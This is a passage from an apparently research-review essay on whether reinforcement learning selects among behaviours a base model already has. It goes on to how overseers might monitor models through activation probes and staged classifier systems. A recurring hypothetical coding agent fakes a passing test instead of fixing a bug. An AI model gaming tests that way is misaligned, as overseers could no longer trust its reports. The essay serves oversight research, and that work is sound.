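The main objection to both hybrids is that the trained model runs at every step. It reads everything written so far, and its predictions determine where the hybrid intervenes. A chess novice might similarly play her own moves except when a watching grandmaster overrules her. If he overrules one move in 25 and she then plays almost as well as he does, we learn that most of her moves were good enough, but not that the grandmaster's knowledge is simple, because he had to analyse every position to decide when to overrule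 her.

Similarly, the hybrids show that reinforcement learning changes few decisions, but not that the mechanism making those decisions is small. The changes behind a few hundred choices could be spread across the whole network, whereas Premise 3 requires the mechanism to be simple or easy to locate.

Zhang and colleagues used only the base model and a simple classifier to predict where the base model and its trained version would differ most. The classifier relied mainly on how unsure the base model was about its next token. It scored 0.97–0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers set it to catch 90% of the positions where the models differed most, between half and two thirds of its warnings were correct. An overseer could therefore find many of the important positions without running the trained model.

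Choosing what to write at the points where the base and trained models disagree is harder. The base model's own top choices there added only 1.5 percentage points to the effect of "Alright", while the trained model's added 5.2. Training only a small controller around a frozen base model would directly test how much machinery these choices need.

The objection doesn't apply to the token cues, because a fixed pair of tokens does the selecting rather than a trained model. They are the best evidence that a selector can be tiny. But they select a general way of working only once, at the start, which is probably the easiest selection a reasoning model has to make. During a long solution, the model must also detect a mistake or abandon a bad approach, and a fixed opening can't specify when to do either.

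### Counting what the base model can already do

Premise 2 would be in doubt if reinforcement learning gave models abilities that their base models lacked. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 it measures reliability, and with a large k it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

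Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

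An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

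To check whether the base models were just guessing the right numbers, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, as expected if it could have written them itself.

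Later experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to reach answers it could already produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered its success over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual questions. Training helped most when the model had few attempts, and its advantage narrowed as the number approached 256, so it had mainly made facts the model already stored easier to recall.

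Distillation gave a different result. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested performed well above its base model no matter how many attempts each had. This fits the low recovery that Venhoff and colleagues found for distilled models, even though the two studies used quite different methods. An obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model produces itself, while distillation supplies answers it might never have produced. If so, an overseer who knows the base model can predict less about the programs a model will have after distillation than after reinforcement learning.

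Pass@k can understate the importance of reinforcement learning because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right from 50% to 99%. The chance of finishing the task then rises from about one in a million to 82%. Training only made an already available action more common at each step, but this turned near-certain failure on the whole task into likely success. Sampling the base model 256 times would almost never reveal that it could do the task.

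Yue and colleagues suggested that training on tasks with many rounds of interaction might expand what models can do. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this suggestion. In several such tasks, including a command-line task, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The result held for three training algorithms and for models from more than one family.

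### Selecting a method and getting better at it

The many-attempts test cannot show how a model improved. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) measured selection and execution separately. It used an invented arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on what it already knew. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first taught the model to work forwards from the start, to work backwards from the result, or to use either method at random. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

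The model that knew both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned to use the forward method for one type of problem and the backward method for the other, which is a clear example of reinforcement changing selection. Models that knew only one method never got better at the type of problem that method was poorly suited to.

Reinforcement learning also improved execution. The model that knew only the backward method could not improve by choosing a different one, but its accuracy on the problems that suited the method rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. This happened only when the training problems were longer than those it had seen before. On problems of the original length, the model that knew both methods learned to choose better, while the single-method models did not improve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that selection improved faster and contributed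 more, and they saw no new methods appear.

This fits the gradient formula, in which programs that still often fail have the most room to improve. The forward method already worked 97% of the time on the problems it suited, while the backward method often failed on long problems.

### When training builds new programs

In other experiments, reinforcement learning did produce methods that the starting model practically never used. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers wrote a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none in 128 attempts per puzzle before training, and solved all of them afterwards.

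Ordinary training had failed because the model's attempts all scored the same. The usual algorithm has the model attempt a problem several times and favours the attempts that score better than the others, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. An all-or-nothing reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, which helps to explain the dispute.

Sun and colleagues got around this by first giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. This raised the rate of fully correct programs only slightly, to below 1%, but that was enough for learning to continue when they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate seemed almost unchanged for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply towards 100%. Someone who stopped testing during those 450 steps would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

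The paper also describes an earlier experiment, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could do on puzzles that its base version handled poorly. But it notes that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could observe new programs forming. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, it solved nothing on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it could solve such problems within 16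 attempts.

Early in training, the model only got better at applying single rules. Later it began to merge several rules into one valid step and reused these merged steps on new problems. Training the model to imitate only its successful attempts worked less well, because it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in them. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were more common in failures.

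Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same process in a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. The model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and used it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. These shortcuts are new programs, much like the lever routine that rats learned in the study by Wolff and colleagues.

The length limit makes the result somewhat less impressive. With more room, the original model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time, so training may have taught it a faster way to do something it could already do slowly. Shortcuts also did not reliably appear unless the original training data contained runs of consecutive simplifications, even when single simplifications were just as common.

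*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also argues that training does more than select. With detailed rewards, a small model's rate of producing a target behaviour rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while an all-or-nothing reward had failed. This is weaker evidence for new abilities, because the base model could probably already produce the behaviour by the standard Yue and colleagues used. At a 0.5% rate, it would appear at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time.

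Researchers disagree about when models learn to combine skills.

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models went on to solve problems that needed combinations of steps they had not met in training, though some structures remained difficult.
- In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning combined skills successfully if the model had first learned each one separately. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10.5% for one that had imitated worked examples of combined tasks.
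- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. Training on combined tasks improved both the combination and the separate skills, while training on separate skills did not reliably help with the combination.

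Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model is an exception to the last of these findings. Reinforcement learning on chains of problems did not teach it to chain problems together unless it had already seen short chains. So training on combined tasks seems to help, but may not be enough if the model hasn't already seen simpler examples.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model and the choice of problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a partly trained base model raised success with both 1 and 32 attempts. If the model had first imitated worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved only its reliability. These findings conflict with those of Yue and colleagues less than they may seem to, since the base models in that study often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the trained models. *Curriculum Reinforcement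 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that training on a planned sequence of problems often improved results with both few and many attempts, while standard training was less consistent at 256 attempts.

A language model can in principle write any token at any step, so every new method is a new selection of tokens. If that is enough to defend premise 2, no possible result could count against the premise. The same difficulty arose with the rats, whose lever routine could be one program or a chain of small selected movements. An overseer needs to know whether someone who tested the base model would have found the behaviour. A list of the base model's programs would probably have included step-by-step checking and the forward and backward methods if the model had them, but it would not have included the solutions to the factory puzzles.

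The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of premise 2. When developers apply fairly short reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using an all-or-nothing reward and problems the model sometimes solves, most of the improvement seems to come from selecting better among things it can already do. Harder problems, partial credit and longer training make the model more likely to learn new programs.

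### How far this bears on frontier systems

Neither hybrid study used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' largest had 8 billion. Both studies concentrated on mathematics problems with a single correct answer and limited answers to about 2,000 tokens (Venhoff and colleagues) or about 8,000 (Zhang and colleagues). The most capable AI agents work on much longer tasks, where success often depends on how other people or programs respond.

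Recovery could be either higher or lower in larger models. Among the reinforcement-trained models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, recovery on competition problems was lower in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones. Among the distilled models, it was higher in the larger ones, perhaps because a larger base model already has more of the teacher's methods. A frontier base model might already have so many programs that training adds few new ones, or its training might be so long that it adds many.

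Differences in training are probably a bigger problem than differences in size. The clearest results come from models that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. Commercial developers usually train in several stages, and Wang and colleagues warn that these may add abilities that no opening cue could elicit. The best evidence on this comes from the 32-billion-parameter model that learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Its hybrid recovered only 14–29% of the gain, about as little as for the distilled model of the same size.

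An overseer of a frontier system therefore should not assume that all of its dangerous programs were present in the base model. Testing the base model is still worthwhile, because programs already there are the easiest for reinforcement learning to make common. But the overseer would also need to test the model during training, including after long periods when its scores hardly changed.

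## Whether a trained model contains a separate selector

Reinforcement learning could change mostly what a model selects even if no part of the model specialises in selecting. Premise 3, that the selector is simpler than the programs or easier to locate, therefore needs separate evidence. It can also be true only if a trained model has a selector, which cannot be determined from the model's behaviour alone.

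### One behaviour, several explanations

The coding agent from earlier, which can either repair a bug or fake a passing test, might repair the bug 70% of the time before training and 90% afterwards. At least three versions of the policy formula fit these numbers.

| What the agent contains | Before training | After training | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always repairs and one that always fakes | Selects the repair program 70% of the time | Selects it 90% of the time | Selection |
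| A single program with a random element | Repairs 70% of the time | Repairs 90% of the time | Execution |
| A careful program that repairs 90% of the time and a careless one that repairs 40% | Selects the careful program 60% of the time | Always selects it | Selection |

An overseer would want to know which explanation is right. If faking is a separate program, blocking that program ends the faking. If the agent instead has a careful program and a careless one, training has already shifted selection as far as it can toward the careful program, which still fakes one pass in ten.

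Longer stretches of behaviour give a little more evidence about whether an agent has a separate selector. Suppose each attempt takes three steps and the agent cheats on 30% of steps overall. An agent that selects one program at the start and sticks to it will be honest throughout in 70% of attempts and cheat throughout in 30%, while an agent that chooses independently at each step will do so in only 34% and 3%. But each step a language model takes depends on everything it has already written, so one cheating step can make the next more likely even if nothing inside the network maintains a selection. Researchers could check for this by replacing a cheating first step with an honest one and seeing whether the agent goes back to cheating.

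Changing the network itself is a more direct test. If a set of activations is the selector, altering them should change how often the agent fakes a pass without changing how good its fakes or its repairs are. Damaging the agent's ability to fake should not change how often it tries to, at least until it learns from the failures. If training changed only the selector, restoring the original selector in the trained model should undo the whole change in behaviour.

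Even if one candidate passes, others may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in different ways, such as checking for "at least one" and "not both" and combining the answers, or checking for "only the first" and "only the second".

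The researchers tested candidate algorithms by setting some neurons to the values they would have on a different input, then checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. Many subsets of the network, known as circuits, could also compute XOR on their own.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Controlled changes to the inputs led the search method to return circuits that differed in structure but did the same job. Someone who found one circuit on honest prompts and another on dishonest ones could easily mistake them for two programs.

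Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. That standard suits an overseer quite well, but it is harder to check for a language model than for a network that computes XOR, which has only four possible inputs. Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so two accounts of its selector could agree on all the prompts researchers try and disagree on an important one they haven't tried.

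### What counts as one program

Researchers also have to decide how large a program is. Take an agent that someone has asked to speed up a website.

| Unit | An example of selection | What then counts as execution |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Acting as a careful assistant | Everything the agent does in that role |
| Plan | Storing copies of popular pages | The steps that set this up |
| Tool call | Editing a settings file | The contents of the edit |
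| Reasoning step | Checking an earlier calculation | The wording and arithmetic of the check |
| Token | Writing a particular word | Nothing |

Every unit of action except the token contains further selections. For example, if training teaches an agent to back up a settings file before editing it, the agent executes the same plan better but also selects a different tool call.

For tokens, premise 2 is true by definition, and premise 3 is also true. The network outputs a probability for each possible token, and a short piece of ordinary code outside the network draws one at random. An operator can set this code to always take the most likely token, which would turn a 70–30 split between two tokens into 100–0 without changing any weights. This selector is simple and easy to locate, but it works from probabilities the network has already computed, much as the 2001 model of the basal ganglia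 receives its salience values from elsewhere.

Studies of training give some reasons to prefer units larger than a single token. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) argues that assigning credit to single tokens is valid but inefficient. If a 20-token reasoning step improves the result and each token contributes a twentieth of the improvement, detecting one token's contribution takes about 400 times as many samples as detecting the whole step's. A token's credit also depends on how the model words the step, while the step's value depends only on where it starts and ends.

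For agents that use tools, the action may be the better unit of analysis. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that action tokens, the ones an agent sends to its environment, make up less than 16% of what it writes, and the rest is reasoning. The researchers also measured the training signal token by token. On action tokens, this measure was higher for tasks where the agent's results were more mixed (a correlation of 0.54), but on reasoning tokens they could not distinguish any such relationship from noise.

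*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead separates tokens that set the strategy from tokens that carry it out. It reports that training improves execution first, because one wrong calculation can ruin a solution, and that planning becomes the bottleneck later. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw selection improve faster in their invented arithmetic. The order probably depends on whether the model starts training worse at selection or at execution, so neither result gives a general rule.

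A model could therefore have an easily located selector for tool calls and none for personas, or the reverse, so a claim to have found "the selector" is incomplete unless it specifies the unit being selected.

### A system with a selector built in

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues built a system at Google with a separate selector, using a method they call *internal RL*. The task is to visit coloured squares in a set order. In one version, the agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk to the squares by controlling its eight joints. The agent gets a single reward at the end, and only if it has completed the whole sequence correctly.

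The base model is a small network that learned to predict the next action and observation from records of agents doing similar tasks. The records contained no rewards or labels for where an agent was heading. In the grid version, they covered 16 sequences of six colours, all built from the same four pairs. The test sequence had twelve colours and used the same pairs, but none of its transitions between pairs appeared in the records. If the base model sampled its own actions, it would complete a test task about once in a million attempts.

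The researchers then froze the base model, which means that they stopped its weights from changing, and looked for programs inside it. The network passes a list of activations, e, from layer to layer. For each destination, they trained a matrix U that adjusts these activations partway through:

e ← e + Ue

When they switched these matrices on in the right order, the system completed the new sequences at a high rate. One small linear adjustment could therefore call "go to blue" as a program, although the base model had only learned to predict one action at a time.

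Linear probes could read the destination from the middle layers onwards, generally with the best results in the later layers, but controlling the destination worked best in the middle layers. Presumably the later layers are already turning the destination into particular movements, so a change there comes too late. An overseer who looked for a selector by finding the layer with the best probe might therefore edit the wrong layer.

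Up to this point, the researchers had supplied both the destinations and the timing. They next trained a *metacontroller* to find both without labels. At each moment t, it proposes a new code, z̃ₜ, consisting of eight numbers, and a switching unit outputs a value βₜ between 0 and 1. The code in force is then

zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁

The old code stays when β is 0, the new code replaces it when β is 1, and values in between blend the two. For example, if a number in the code is 0.2 and its proposed value is 0.8, a β of 0.1 moves it only to 0.26. Another part of the metacontroller converts the code into a matrix U, which adjusts the frozen base model as before.

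During this stage, the metacontroller had access to the whole record, including the agent's later actions, because an agent's first few steps often fit several destinations. β settled near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent changed destination, although the training did not explicitly push the switch to be all-or-nothing.

In the last stage, the researchers replaced the part that had access to the future with a small policy that has access only to the past, and they trained only this policy with reinforcement learning. The policy picks a code, the base model acts under that code until the switch fires, and the policy picks again. In the grid, a task that allows up to 100 moves requires about six choices of code if each code lasts for one pair of colours. The policy learns which code to pick in each state, μ(o | s), while the probabilities of actions under each code,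 π(a | s, o), stay fixed.

| What the researchers trained with reward | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|
| Choice of codes, with the learned switch and a frozen base model | High success rate |
| The base model's own actions | Failed to learn |
| Choice of codes, with a new code at every step | Some early success, but no learning |
| Choice of codes, after training the base model and metacontroller together | Close to zero |
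| CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | Close to zero |

The version that picked a new code at every step shows how much persistence matters. It sometimes succeeded early on, but it made so many choices per attempt that it was impossible to tell from the reward which ones had helped. The ant's results are measured relative to the expert agents that produced the records, and those agents completed only 70% of the test tasks.

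Reward can therefore teach a system a hard new task through selection alone. But the researchers had fixed the programs in advance, so the result does not show whether reward would still act through selection alone if it could also change the programs.

The selector is a simple policy with one recurrent layer, compared with six or eight in the base models, and it outputs eight numbers. However, it takes its input from the middle of the base model, after that model has done much of the work of interpreting the scene.

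Its control over the ant is also weaker than the learning results suggest. When Kobayashi and colleagues forced a single code on the ant partway through a run, the ant reached the matching colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition absent from the records, the code raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes came from a noisy sampling process, which may have weakened them. Some failures may also have been in execution, with the ant setting off for the right square but never reaching it. Whatever the cause, someone who used the code to predict which colour the ant would reach would usually have been wrong.

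### Why the base model had to be frozen

The most informative comparison for premise 3 is the one in which the base model and the metacontroller were trained together. The metacontroller's training objective rewards better predictions of the agent's actions and penalizes the information in its codes. With a frozen base model, encoding the next destination at each change adds little information and greatly improves the predictions, so switches that matched the true changes of destination appeared over a wide range of penalties.

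When training could change both the base model and the metacontroller, the pattern disappeared. At most penalty levels, the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning, so a single code covered the whole sequence and there were no separate destinations to select. The system still met its training objective. In the ant version, the base model began joint training with pretrained weights that already contained the programs, but this did not preserve the separation.

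Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually let most or all of the weights change, which looks more like the joint version. The comparison is imperfect because the joint training here imitated records instead of using reward. The researchers also judged by eye whether the switches matched the destinations, and drew the detailed curves from one randomly chosen base model. Still, the result suggests that pretraining can produce callable programs, and that later training may not keep them separate from whatever calls them.

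The experiment also does not show that the base model had a selector of its own, because the researchers added this one. The base model must have selected destinations somehow when it ran alone, and probes could read them, but computations spread across the whole network can also produce a readable destination.

### Options that reward builds

Hierarchical reinforcement learning faced the same problem earlier. *Natural Option Critic* (2018) explains that when Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options (the field's name for programs) in 1999, they included a separate policy to choose among them. That policy is a full selector, and it is easy to find because the designer wrote it.

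In a later method called option-critic, the agent learns the options from reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how, with poorly chosen settings, the options can shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option can grow until it covers the whole task. In both cases, the agent behaves like one with no hierarchy. The second case is much the same as the single early switch that Kobayashi and colleagues saw in joint training.

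*When Do Options Help?* (2026) found that an individual option had stopped learning in a given state in about 60% of cases, and that adding more options did not change that rate. Performance improved anyway, because the chance that every option had failed in the same state fell from 59% to 4%. Simple redundancy would produce a similar drop, since six options that each fail independently in 60% of states would all fail together in only about 5%. The failures were also repairable, since restarting exploration cut the expected length of a run with one option from 306.7 steps to 55.4.

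The agent had a selector and did better with a longer list of options, but the options served as backups for one another. An overseer who assumed that each option was a distinct behaviour would have misread the system, even if they could see the selector.

### Expert routers

Many large language models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, which saves computation. *PR2* (2026) writes the probability of the next token as a sum over possible routes through the experts. This sum has the same form as the policy formula, with a route in place of a program.

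Expert routing resembles action selection mostly in form. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 picks for every token. A behaviour such as checking a calculation takes many tokens, and so thousands of picks. For a route to count as a program, the routers would have to coordinate those picks somehow.

Single experts do not correspond to behaviours either. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would pick a given expert, and grouped all the features by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 in one group. On average, they fell into about 11 groups, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert because they rarely come up together and so do not interfere with each other.

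They also point out that developers usually train routers to spread the work evenly. An animal that spread its behaviour evenly would flee as often as it ate. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that routers that are randomly initialised and never trained can do about as well as trained ones. That would be odd if the router's job were to choose behaviours.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) disagrees about how specialised the experts are, describing them as performing precise tasks. But its examples include handling word endings and joining clauses with words such as "and". Even on this view, a route is closer to the details of executing an action, such as which muscles to use, than to the selection of one.

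A model developer has, in effect, tested putting the original selector back. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run, mostly on coding tasks, in which the routers drifted. In one layer, the share of experts that received less than a tenth of the average work rose from 0.5% to 22% over 20 training steps. The developers then restored every router to its state before reinforcement learning and left all other weights unchanged. The balance of work recovered, and the benchmark scores did not change.

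If reinforcement learning had taught the routers to select better behaviours, restoring them should have lowered the scores. Each of the twenty steps used about 25,000 attempts, which makes the small number of steps less of a concern. When the developers froze the routers from the start, scores grew normally. *What Broke & Why* also found that freezing the router made training stable but limited how capable the model eventually became. Router training may therefore improve the model, but the improvement could just as well come from a better division of computation as from a better choice of behaviour.

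Other experiments show that routing can affect what a model writes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) pushed a router towards an expert associated with words about time, which raised the probability that the next word would be about time from 17% to 49%. The same method raised the probability of discourse words by only 7%. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to the routers' scores. The answers became more varied, but they were often less accurate than equally varied answers produced by making the choice of tokens more random.

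The best case for treating routers as selectors comes from *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026). In that study, another model labelled each sentence of a model's reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, recall of a fact, reflection or conclusion. A probe on the router scores from nine layers identified each token's label about as well as a probe on the model's full activations (0.659 and 0.658, on a scale where always guessing the most common label scores 0.096). But a router computes its scores directly from those activations, so the scores would carry traces of what the model is doing even if the router selected nothing.

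The researchers then stopped the routers from picking experts associated with a given label. Blocking 200 planning experts, out of about 6,100 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, shortened its answers to a set of mathematics problems by 22%. Blocking reflection experts made the answers 5% longer, although one might expect it to stop the endless re-checking. With settings tuned separately for each of four models and four benchmarks, blocking planning experts shortened answers by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen experts usually made answers longer.

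To see what had changed, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng rewound one model to 314 points after its first answer. They let it continue from each point twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the planning experts blocked. The model still planned with the experts blocked, but its next plan was about six times as likely to be to finish as to try a new approach. Normally, the two were equally likely.

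Routing therefore influenced a choice between courses of action as well as dividing up computation. But the name "planning experts" could mislead, because the model still planned without them. The researchers found this scattered set of 200 experts by trial, and blocking them affected the choice only while the block was in place. When the researchers lifted it after about a sentence, the postponed check usually came back, which suggests that the tendency to check lay outside those experts.

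### How the brain and a trained network differ

Neuroscientists who study selection know where to start looking, because the basal ganglia are in the same place in every rat and have a similar layout in every vertebrate. Researchers know of no comparable structure in language models. They cannot predict which experts matter in one model from those that matter in another, because each network develops its own arrangement during training. In the hybrid reasoning experiments, the selector was an entire trained model.

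Learning is also less divided in a network. In the standard account of the brain, dopamine trains synapses in the striatum while the cortex learns largely in other ways. In a language model, one procedure usually adjusts all the weights to improve the same score, and as the gradient formula showed, it assigns credit to both selection and execution. The brain's division is not perfect, since rats can store a learned movement partly in the striatum. But ordinary training favors separating selection from execution in a network only if the separation improves the score.

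The pressure to select one action also differs in a language model, which has no body for its programs to compete over. Writing one token at a time creates some competition, but the model can still refuse a request in one sentence and partly fulfil it in the next sentence of the same answer. An agent can also start several copies of itself and pursue a different plan in each. The basal ganglia are thought to hold actions back until something releases them, but a language model always produces a next token, so disabling any selector it had would not stop its output.

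Researchers have better access to trained models than to brains. They can record or silence only some of an animal's neurons, but in a model whose weights they hold, they can record every activation, change any weight, and rerun the same moment with one thing changed. This access does not solve the identification problem, since Méloux and colleagues had it for a network of a few neurons and still could not settle on one explanation. It does allow decisive experiments on particular candidates. For example, nobody can return a rat's striatum to its state before training while leaving the rest of the brain as it is, but the MiMo developers did the equivalent with their routers.

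## Monitoring what a model is about to do

Nobody has located a general selector in a language model, but an overseer may only need to read the result of a selection somewhere in the network before the model acts on it. For example, if a coding agent is about to fake a passing test, the overseer could look for evidence in four places.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
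| Capability tests | Whether the agent is able to write a convincing fake | Before anyone uses the agent |
| Activations | Whether it is about to write one | Before the act |
| Written reasoning | What the agent has written about its intentions | Before the act, if it writes any |
| Output | Whether it has written one | After the agent has written it |

A capable agent can pass a test of its ability to fake even if it never fakes in practice. Inspecting the agent's output is more direct, but some actions do damage before anyone can inspect the output. The agent's written reasoning is easy to read, but it may leave out what led to the choice.

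A signal from the model's activations is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to stop the action. It should also come from something that helps cause the action, because a signal that merely accompanies the action may no longer predict it when the model or its circumstances change. And it should be easier to interpret than the action itself. If a simple rule can recognise a forbidden command and block it before it runs, predicting the command adds little.

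### Training and testing a probe

The usual way to look for such a signal is to train a probe.

1. Researchers run the model on many prompts and record its activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token before the answer.
2. They label each recording with what the model went on to do.
3. They fit a formula that converts the activations into a probability of that behaviour.
4. They test the formula on cases they did not use for fitting.

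In a linear probe, the formula is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.82. Activations of 0.5 and 1 give −1, or a probability of 0.27. To cover a longer text, Anthropic has trained probes on the average of the activations over all its tokens, and on moving averages.

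Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score can still mislead if the harmful and harmless cases differ in some obvious way, such as their subject. A careful test includes unfamiliar kinds of cases and compares the probe with a classifier given only the text.

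### Rare harms and false alarms

AUROC also does not show how many alarms will be false. Suppose 1 in 10,000 choices is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful choices but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the expected results over a million choices.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful choices | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless choices | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The probe raises about 105 false alarms for each true one. If 1 choice in 100 were harmful, the ratio would be roughly one to one.

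A second check can make the probe's alarms usable. If a slower reviewer confirms 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This works only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

OpenAI uses this kind of arrangement on its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that small classifiers read the activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the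 models it monitors. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes as a first stage.

Rarity also makes training harder, because developers may have only a handful of real examples of the behaviour they fear. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes on spam and honesty tasks. With one to ten positive examples, probes generally did better when trained with many negative examples than with an equal number. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many generated examples made the probes worse.

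### Reading and changing a plan

The clearest case of a signal that meets all three requirements comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that had learned from reward to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's designers had not given it a planner or a model of the game.

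Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, and another to predict which way it would next push a box off the square. Each probe had 160 parameters and read only the activations for the square it was making a prediction about. The probes did far better than versions that read the board itself, so they probably weren't computing good moves themselves. Together, the predictions formed routes that usually connected boxes to targets before the agent had moved the boxes.

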